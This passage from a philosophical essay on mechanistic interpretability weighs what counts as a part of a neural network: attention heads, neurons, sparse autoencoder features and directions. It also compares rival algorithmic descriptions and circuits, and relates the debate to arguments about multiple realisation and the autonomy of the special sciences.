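Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that even a functional explanation has to correspond to parts, because it is a "mechanism sketch", a mechanistic explanation with some of the structural details left out. On this view, "find the state, then look up its capital" explains a network's answer only if something in the network does each step, even if we can't yet say what. David Kaplan and Craver added that a scientific model explains more when more of its variables correspond to relevant parts and causes.

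Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* presents the opposing case. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta points to neuroscience models that explain a feature of neural circuits by showing that a certain computation is the most efficient way to do a job. Many mechanisms could perform the computation, and the explanation doesn't break any of them into parts. Adding details about one mechanism would not improve the explanation. Kaplan and Craver replied that they had only asked for more of the relevant details, and that such models are still abstract descriptions of mechanisms.

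For neural networks, much of this dispute depends on what someone is trying to explain. An efficiency argument can explain why a network would compute a certain function, which is a question at Marr's computational level, and it can be right whatever the network's parts are. But whether a claim about how the network computes that function is right depends on those parts. If someone claims that a network first works out the state and then its capital, but nothing in the network ever represents the state, the claim is false, and adding detail can't fix it.

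A more basic objection is that a neural network has no parts of the required kind. Strict mechanists want physical components, but computers usually simulate a network by multiplying matrices, and no separate object on the chip corresponds to each neuron. Rabiza (2024) replies in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that we can treat networks as functional mechanisms, whose components we identify by what they do with variables rather than by what they are made of. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, likewise has a tape and a device that reads it, even if nobody has built one. Functional components are enough for judging high-level descriptions of a network, because the low-level description we compare them with consists of weights and activations, not parts of the chip.

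Molina Marchese (2026) warns in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* that mechanists commit themselves to more than they admit, because explaining a type of mental state by identifying it with a type of mechanism reduces the state to the mechanism. This isn't a problem for a single network, but it would become one if a second network had the same high-level variable in quite different parts.

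### What happens when a head is removed

An attention head seems an obvious candidate for a part, since it has its own weights and adds its own output to the residual stream. But experiments that remove a head are hard to interpret because the rest of the model may partly compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

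Neuroscientists have had the same trouble. Briefly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, which makes the silenced region look more necessary than it is. Redundancy can make a region look less necessary than it is. In mice preparing to move, activity in one hemisphere quickly recovered after researchers briefly silenced it, but when they silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover in time. Each hemisphere could restore the other, so anyone who tested them one at a time might have concluded that neither was involved.

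Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who proposes a head as a part should state what operation it performs and predict which later quantities will and will not change after an intervention. They should also check whether a smaller or larger unit explains the behaviour equally well, because the architecture sets the boundaries of a head and training may have divided the work differently.

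### Why researchers turned away from neurons

There is a similar case for treating the neurons of an MLP as parts of the network, since each applies its nonlinear function separately. Some neurons have also helped explain real mistakes. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

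Many neurons looked less orderly. For example, one in another image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space.

Two neurons can store three concepts in this way. Their activations are a point in a plane, and the concepts can have directions 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and replacing negative values with zero gives the right answer. If the first two are present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which still identifies them but halves their strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme works only when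 few concepts occur together. Each neuron helps store several concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If models use superposition, we need a way to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes a list of activations x from the model, computes a larger set of feature values f₁, f₂, … from it, and tries to rebuild x from them:

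fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a direction in the model's activation space, c is a constant, and training adjusts all of these to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most features are zero on any one input. In 2023, as Rabiza describes, Anthropic researchers broke down a layer with 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, using 8 billion data points. There were features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

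A feature can be easy to interpret without being part of the model, because the autoencoder computes the value fᵢ and the model may never do so. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that a feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so a circuit traced through such features can become too large to handle. Average scores for a whole autoencoder often don't show whether it has found something the model learned or only structure that a network with random weights would also have.

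Another problem is that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that autoencoder features are not a unique way of dividing up a model's activity. In some cases, the features may differ because each autoencoder has found a different subset of a very large number of real features. The autoencoders conflict only if they divide the same activity in incompatible ways.

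Larger units may be more stable. According to Hu and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual features can differ between autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy remain reproducible. A subspace, such as a plane, is the set of points you can reach by moving along certain directions. One autoencoder might describe positions in a plane by how far they lie to the east and north, and another by how far they lie to the north-east and north-west. Their features would differ even though they describe the same plane. We would then have more reason to count the plane as a part than any of the four directions. Treating the plane as a unit would also fit Zaghw and colleagues' theorem, which allows us to change coordinates within a block. The description would be coarser, because it would assign a variable to the plane and not to any one direction in it.

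Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to list all of a model's parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's main historical aim as decomposing models into interpretable components. It gives the new priorities as work that can help with safety within about 18 months and research at other levels of abstraction. This is a judgement about what is useful now, and it leaves open whether models have such components.

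### The return to neurons

By late 2026 several researchers were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, and estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

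Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from neurons whose jobs grew during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw it only at the end of training. But Cammarata says that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. A determined reader can find a common theme in almost any list, so the estimate needs support from a test that a bad description could fail.

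In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave the descriptions to another model. That model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. They also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is better evidence, because a description that merely sounded right would not repair the damage. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

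The number of functions a neuron has also depends on whether we count its triggers or its contributions. Each MLP neuron contributes by multiplying its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adding the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated triggers but one contribution. The mechanistic account supports counting contributions, because Machamer and colleagues identify a component's function with what it does in the mechanism. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

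They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So even if single neurons are parts of the network, a variable such as "the state is Texas" probably corresponds to a group of them.

The groups may be large. Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. These results are compatible with each neuron having one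 job, but a list of the neurons needed for one token would be far too long to explain anything. A high-level description therefore still has to group neurons, and its author has to justify the groups.

Neurons compare well with autoencoder features by other measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as autoencoders produce. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that in practical tests, steering a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but using neurons to detect harmful text usually worked less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

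The argument for using neurons as units doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no special axes. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the MLPs, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers can use neurons as units inside the MLPs but still have to work with directions in the residual stream.

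### Whether a direction can be a part

Being spread over many neurons doesn't by itself stop a direction from being a part of the network. Biologists accept parts with untidy boundaries. For example, they count a synapse as one part because of what it does, although it consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them. Kästner and Crook likewise expect the working parts of networks to include subspaces.

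There are too many directions for each one to count as a part. A wind from the south-west has a northward component, an eastward component, and a component along every other line on the compass. These are all real quantities, but we wouldn't call them parts of the wind. One component can still matter more than the others if something responds specifically to it, as a boat on rails would respond only to the wind along the track.

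The small network that computes "x1 and x2" has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, but at least five quantities in it pass the restated test: h1, h2, the two rotated coordinates that recover x1 and x2, and the total h1 + h2. Each varies with the input, and changing any of them can change the answer. The difference h1 − h2 fails because the output neuron uses only the total, which equals 1.28 x1 + 0.60 x2. Only the total passes by the standard of the boat on rails. The network keeps its inputs separate in the sense that we can recover both, but no later neuron uses them separately.

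The linear representation hypothesis is that directions correspond to the concepts a network uses. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated third. The effects of these directions change with their strength and with what else is added, so successful steering can't establish that a direction is a part of the network.

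One could object that these directions were trained for steering and may not be ones the model uses. Hewitt replies that directions from autoencoders are no more natural, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural". The restated test is a partial definition. Steering shows only that a direction can affect the output. If the model uses a direction, its activations should also vary along that direction on ordinary inputs, and this variation should affect the output.

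It is probably better to think of the value along a direction as a property of a part than as a part. A valve can respond to the pressure in a boiler, and an explanation of the boiler has to include the pressure, even though it isn't a component like the valve. Similarly, a high-level variable can be a property of a layer or a group of neurons, provided that something later in the network responds to it.

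Whether the sums in the adding network meet this condition depends on how strictly it is applied. Anna's *a* + *b* is a property of the first two hidden neurons, and Ben's *b* + *c* is a property of the last two. The output neuron responds to both, but only through the total of all three numbers. If a variable needs a later neuron that responds to it alone, Anna's and Ben's sums both fail, and Carla is right that the network has no intermediate result. The hand-built same-or-different network meets this strict requirement for its first pair, because one neuron in its second hidden layer adds up that pair's two neurons and nothing else. But the requirement may be too strict, since a quantity can affect the output even if no later neuron responds to it alone. If changing the sum only has to change the output, Anna's and Ben's sums both pass.

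## Deciding whether the remaining rivals conflict

Anna's and Ben's sums both meet the looser requirement for belonging to the adding network, so the checks so far rule out neither description. This is a problem only if the descriptions contradict each other, since two descriptions can look quite different and both be true of the same network.

### Four ways for descriptions to differ

Some rivals are one description with different labels, like these two formulas that fitted an XOR network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*:

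(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

The two remaining rivals differ only in swapping 0 and 1 in the intermediate steps. Anyone can convert one into the other without looking at the network again, so they don't conflict.

The same algorithm can also fit that network equally well with the step "A or B" in either of two neurons. The researchers count the two mappings as incompatible explanations because each describes a different route from input to output. But each mapping passed its own interchange tests, so overwriting either neuron changes the answer as the formula predicts. The mappings contradict each other only if someone also claims that the step happens in one neuron and nowhere else. That claim matters to anyone who wants to delete the step, because deleting it in one neuron may leave it working in the other.

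Descriptions at different levels agree if the coarser one follows from the finer one by dropping or merging variables. Carla's description of the adding network keeps all three copied numbers. Merging the first two gives Anna's *a* + *b*, and merging the last two gives Ben's *b* + *c*. Carla contradicts Anna and Ben only if she adds that the network has no intermediate result. Hu and colleagues also regard descriptions in terms of neurons, features and circuits as compatible, because they apply at different scales. But descriptions at different levels can still conflict, since the coarser one may include a step that the finer one rules out.

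The remaining rivals are algorithms with different intermediate steps. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both results are 1. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks that at least one is 1.

| A | B | A or B | not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
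| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No relabelling can turn one pair of steps into the other. "A or B" and "not both" have the same values on (0, 1) as on (1, 0), so they don't record which input was 1. "A without B" and "B without A" do record this, but they have the same values on (0, 0) as on (1, 1).

The two algorithms differ in more than notation, because two made-up networks that both compute XOR each fit only one of them, and not the same one. In both networks, a positive output counts as 1. The counting network has the hidden neurons u = max(0, A + B) and v = max(0, A + B − 1), and outputs u − 2v. The difference network has r = max(0, A − B) and s = max(0, B − A), and outputs r + s. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying u from the source in the counting network gives u = 2 and v = 0, so the output becomes positive. The algorithm with "A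 or B" and "not both" also gives 1 after the matching exchange, because both of its steps are then 1. In the difference network, all hidden neurons are 0 on both inputs, so copying their values from one input to the other can't change the answer.

A larger network could contain both sets of neurons, and then each algorithm would describe something in it. Two researchers would disagree about that network only if each claimed to have described everything it does to get the answer.

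### Seventy-five circuits for copying words

The circuits that researchers extract from language models often share few edges, which might mean they run different algorithms. Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues examined this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping a task fixed and changing only how common its words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target.

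The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five conditions and three word samples per condition. Their search compared each prompt with a spoiled version in which random words replaced the repeated ones. It removed an edge if replacing that edge's signal with the one from the spoiled version barely changed the model's output.

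The circuits look specialised when compared by their edges. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, about 27% of the circuits' edges occurred in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest. The largest model's circuits for the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but its circuits for the bands of more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones.

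But repeated searches within one band found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Despite these differences, a circuit from one sample of words worked as well on another sample from the same band.

In the main test of specialisation, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the improvement on every band. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped mostly with rare words. But the added edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, while an equal number of random edges helped very little. The band-specific edges' small advantage on their own band disappeared when the researchers set removed signals to zero. This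 disappearance is weak evidence, because the larger models could hardly do the task under this harsher treatment.

The circuits also share a core, though only in a loose sense. Edges found in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. (The smallest model was poor at the task to begin with.) The core shared by all five conditions contained a disproportionate number of the attention heads already known for copying. Some of these heads attend to the preceding word, and others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next.

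Swapping activity between prompts gave the same result. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the best layer of each model above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with a prompt from the same band. The one real effect of frequency they found was that the model settles on a rare word in later layers than on a common one. A second set of 75 circuits, for choosing between "is" and "are", also transferred broadly between bands, but its circuits for rarer words were not consistently bigger.

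### Whether the tests would have detected a difference

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If a prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore everything after the cue except a final query, and recall the query's partner from a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

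The researchers then ran their usual search on the six models. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a known difference.

But the two rules usually give different answers to the same query, so a circuit for one fails on the other because it computes the wrong function. The XOR algorithms give the same answer on every input, so if a model contained the counting network and the difference network as separate circuits, both would score 100% on any set of inputs and the transfer test couldn't distinguish them. Swapping the residual stream at the last position wouldn't necessarily help, because in most of the Pythia models the best layer was near the end, where the target may already be available regardless of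 the steps that led to it. The evidence about attention heads bears more directly on the steps of copying and makes a common mechanism plausible there. In general, though, transfer between circuits shows that they compute the same function, not that they compute it in the same way.

Shared parts don't guarantee a shared algorithm either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that one of the heads for the name task kept its overall role but carried different internal signals for different sentence patterns.

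The result also depends on whether circuits are compared by component or by connection. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. For the strict core in the largest Pythia model, this raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher who tested whole components would conclude that the strict core does the task almost perfectly, even though its connections mostly fail on their own.

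The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of input variation, and relies mainly on one search method. That method keeps or removes an edge at all word positions together, so it would miss a difference in where the model uses the edge. It also doesn't examine features inside a component. The artificial control can't show that the tests would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model. Effects sometimes fail to transfer in such models. For example, the neurons Yavuz selected for one question had similar effects on rephrasings of it but much weaker effects on other questions.

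### One computation or no canonical explanation

Chen and colleagues conclude from their nearly separate circuits for the name task that mechanistic explanations are "inherently non-canonical". This conflicts less than it seems to with the account of one mechanism behind many circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' paper, which shares an author, Jingcheng Niu. Chen and colleagues describe each circuit as one valid realisation among many functionally equivalent mechanisms, and Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against treating any single circuit as *the* mechanism.

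They differ more on where the variety comes from. The search may be noisy, it may pick different edges from a mechanism with spare connections, or the model may have several independent routes to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results support the first two explanations and are merely compatible with independent routes. Chen and colleagues believe their circuits coexist in normal operation, which requires such routes. We can't settle this for the name task using the copying circuits, because they overlapped much more and nobody had pushed the search to avoid edges it had already used. Even independent routes could run the same algorithm, so we would still have to compare their intermediate steps.

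### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without saying what the algorithm is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. By this definition, the two XOR algorithms aren't equivalent, because the difference network fits only one of them. Anna's and Ben's descriptions aren't equivalent either. A network that stored *a* + *b* in one hidden neuron and *c* in another would fit Anna's but not Ben's, because nobody could read *b* + *c* off its hidden neurons.

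The formal version allows for approximate matches. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of circuits that implement the two interpretations, and let d(x, y) measure how much the activations of circuits x and y differ on the same inputs. The distance between the interpretations is the larger of

max over x in I₁ of (min over y in I₂ of d(x, y))

and the same expression with I₁ and I₂ exchanged. In words, it is the furthest that any circuit in either set lies from its nearest counterpart in the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen tolerance.

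Both sets depend on which mappings we allow. If we allow all of them, then by the triviality theorem almost every circuit for a task belongs to every set, so the definition no longer distinguishes the algorithms.

Nobody can list all the circuits in such a set, so Sun and Toneva work with samples. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear map converts one set of activations into the other, and back, with less error. If p is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer, the score is

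1 − |2p − 1|.

Two models that run the same algorithm should be hard to tell apart, so p should be about ½ and the score about 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting models averaged 0.01 against counting models. So this test, unlike transfer between circuits, can distinguish algorithms that compute the same function. It would also distinguish the two XOR networks, since no linear map can recover the counting network's activations from the difference network's.

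On the name task, pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model scored low (0.13 on average), while pairs from the same family scored much higher (0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other). This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Sun and Toneva don't know why some pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

The test can't settle the dispute between Anna and Ben, because it compares two models and Anna and Ben disagree about one. Comparing the adding network with itself would give a high score whichever of them was right. A researcher could treat Chen and colleagues' two circuits as separate models and compare those, but the result would describe two cut-down models rather than intact GPT-2. The method also requires a researcher to first identify which components don't matter, and to choose a level of abstraction.

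### Rivals that no evidence can separate

Some rivals might survive any test. Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence supports two competing theories equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of classical physics that start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions.

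Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The Lagrangian formulation describes it by its position x and velocity v, and derives its motion from the difference between kinetic and potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx², which leads to m dv/dt = −kx.

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum p, and derives the motion from the total energy:

H = p²/2m + ½kx², which leads to dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx.

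The example is less worrying than it seems, because substituting p = mv turns either set of equations into the other. Since every state can be translated, the two formulations are more like the relabelled XOR formulas than the algorithms with different steps. A philosopher could still ask which quantities are fundamental, but interpretability researchers rarely need to.

Underdetermination is also harder to defend for networks than for physics. Physical theories often posit things that nobody can observe directly, and two theories may disagree about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe everything in a network exactly and intervene anywhere. If two descriptions agree with every weight, every activation and the effect of every intervention, no hidden fact about the network remains for them to disagree about. They must then both be true, or differ only on something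 like which quantities deserve to be called steps. In a large model, nobody can run every intervention, so researchers may have to stop while much of the evidence is still uncollected.

### Several explanations, or whichever is useful

Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition, drawing on explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several complementary models. People may want a single explanation partly because they tend to prefer one coherent story and a definite conclusion.

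Pluralism easily explains why two accounts can coexist when they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The XOR experiments are harder for it to explain, because the researchers kept the question and the method of simplifying fixed and still found many explanations. A pluralist who accepts all of them still needs a way to reject false explanations, or "Claude adds by carrying the 1" would be as acceptable as the account with two parallel paths. One reasonable requirement is that we can combine the accepted descriptions into a single consistent one. Anna's and Ben's descriptions meet it because both sums follow from the three copied numbers, but two accounts fail it if each describes a different route to the answer as the only one.

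Others take the pragmatic view that the number of explanations doesn't matter as long as the one we use helps us predict or control the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this view to the dispute over dormant directions, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it still allows prediction and control.

Usefulness is too weak as a general standard, because we can control a model through a variable it doesn't use, such as the parasite feature that linked a subject's gender to the verb. A description that has merely been useful so far is also hard to trust. It is like a model that offers predictions without explanations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to an oracle that we can believe only because of its track record. A safety team usually cares most about situations in which the description has no track record. A pragmatist can reply that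 knowing a model's real intermediate steps is itself useful to such a team. But then the team has to find out whether the model takes those steps, which is the question usefulness was supposed to replace.

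## Testing whether the higher level has regularities of its own

A high-level description may be more than useful if the higher level has autonomy, meaning regularities that hold whatever the low-level details, so long as the high-level facts stay the same. Constellations have no such regularities, since knowing that a star belongs to Orion doesn't help predict how it will behave. Autonomy would therefore be a reason to think that a description reflects the network and not only the describer's taste. It is less clear whether autonomy could also favour Anna's description of the adding network over Ben's.

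### A peg and a board

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives exact sizes for an example of autonomy that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. A wooden board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is wider than the hole. Someone could also list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate that the peg gets stuck. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation at best, because it buries the relevant facts in irrelevant ones and applies only to this peg. The explanation by shape applies to any rigid peg and board of the same sizes.

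Sober objects that the particle account is still an explanation, although it includes more detail than Putnam wants. That detail is relevant, unlike the peg's colour. If different cigarettes cause cancer through different chemicals, a chemist who identifies the chemicals still helps to explain why smokers get cancer. Putnam preferred explanations that bring out laws, and Sober replies that there may be laws about the small parts as well as the large ones.

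Preferring more general explanations also favors descriptions of networks that are too high-level. The counting network and the difference network both compute XOR, but only the counting network computes "A or B" and "not both", so "this network computes XOR" is the more general description. If the more general explanation were always better, we would always prefer stating what a network computes to explaining how. Generality also doesn't help us choose between Anna's and Ben's descriptions, since each fits some networks that the other doesn't.

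### Fodor's argument from money

*Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) makes the best-known case for the autonomy of the special sciences, meaning all sciences other than basic physics. Fodor accepts that every event in economics is also a physical event, but denies that the categories of economics have to match those of physics. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques, so a physical description that covered every payment would be a long list of alternatives. Fodor argues that it would be an enormous coincidence if that list were also a category in physics.

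Suppose it is a law of economics that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. Each type has many physical forms, or realisers:

S₁ = P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ, and S₂ = P₁\* or P₂\* or … or Pₙ\*.

By physical law, each P brings about one of the P\*s, which explains why the economic law holds. But Fodor doesn't think the combined statement "P₁ or P₂ or … brings about P₁\* or P₂\* or …" is a physical law. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but nobody would call it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

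This picture also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. If some unusual realiser of S₁ doesn't lead to any realiser of S₂, the economic law fails in that case, although no physical law does. Similarly, the hand-built same-or-different network follows the rule of answering "yes" when neither pair matches, but once circles have the code 300, the rule fails for some inputs, and the arithmetic explains why. Economists could avoid exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate category, but then they would have no generalisations left.

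Philosophers call this multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the standard example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. Fodor concludes that we have special sciences, such as psychology, because of how the world is put together. He argues that we would still need psychology if brains were on the outside and easy to see, because neuroscience might not have the categories that psychological generalisations require.

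Fodor defends only some of the true ways of grouping things. Many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law mentions this property. A good category has to appear in generalisations that would also hold in cases that haven't occurred. Anna's intermediate sum meets this condition, because if it were 5 and *c* were 4, the output would be 9, whatever the first two neurons held individually. Ben's sum meets it too. Fodor expects the categories of the special sciences to cut across those of physics, and his argument also allows two sets of high-level categories to cut across each other.

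### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that multiple realisation counts against autonomy. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so "jade is green" is not well confirmed.

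Philosophers call a category projectible if finding a property in some of its members gives us reason to expect it in others. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates Kim's point with a drug trial. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it has also helped 50,000 people with "arthritis or lupus". If that combined category were projectible, the trial would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even if nobody in it had lupus.

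Kim thinks the same problem affects pain. Psychologists might confirm that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. But this would be true because of how human brains are wired, so it would give us no reason to expect the same of Martians with very different brains. Fodor says the list of pain's physical realisers is too varied to be a scientific category. Kim asks why pain isn't too varied as well, if it occurs exactly when something on the list does. Psychology would then break up into human psychology, reptile psychology and Martian psychology, each explained by its own physical basis. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, likewise concludes that if psychological terms name multiply realised functional properties, no single science can cover humans, apes, Martians and robots.

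A category has the same problem as jade only when its members differ in whatever makes the regularity hold. One could object that any category can be split as jade can, for example emeralds into African and non-African ones. Kim replies that emeralds from different places are alike in the relevant ways, so evidence from one group carries over to the other.

The two XOR networks differ in this way. Suppose a researcher tests a hundred networks that compute XOR, all of which happen to be counting networks, and finds that a certain exchange of hidden values between inputs always changes the answer. The researcher concludes that XOR networks in general behave this way, but the next one tested is a difference network, where the same exchange has no effect. For predicting the effects of interventions, "XOR network" is therefore a category like jade. It is safer to generalise about the narrower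 category "network that computes 'A or B' and 'not both'", so Kim's argument is a reason to describe networks in more detail, whereas Putnam's is a reason to use less.

The same problem can arise within a single network. In GPT-2, evidence about how copying responds to interventions on the name mover heads may not apply to their backups. Kim's argument is therefore a good reason to check whether the cases grouped under one high-level variable work in the same way. But it doesn't distinguish Anna's description from Ben's, because both group states of the same three neurons, and the same output neuron makes both groupings work.

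### Why different realisers might behave alike

Fodor replied in 1997 that pain and jade are different sorts of category. As Block reports it, only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas pain could have realisers that nobody has come across, such as states of silicon. Block thinks this only strengthens Kim's case, because we have even less reason to project from known cases to an open-ended list. Fodor's distinction suggests that "pain" isn't just a name for a list, but it doesn't explain why pain's realisers should behave alike. Franklin (2022) writes in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences* that Fodor regarded autonomy as real but mysterious. Fodor's answer to Kim also contains the question from which Loewer (2009) took his title, *Why is there anything except physics?*

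Block tries to remove the mystery. In Walt Disney films teacups think and talk, but the laws of nature don't allow this, because thinking requires more structure than a teacup has. Block calls such limits the Disney Principle. The realisers of a complicated process have to resemble each other to some extent, because there are only so many ways to build something that carries it out. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also produce similarities, by favouring things that do a certain job. (The philosopher David Papineau had made a similar point about selection in 1993.)

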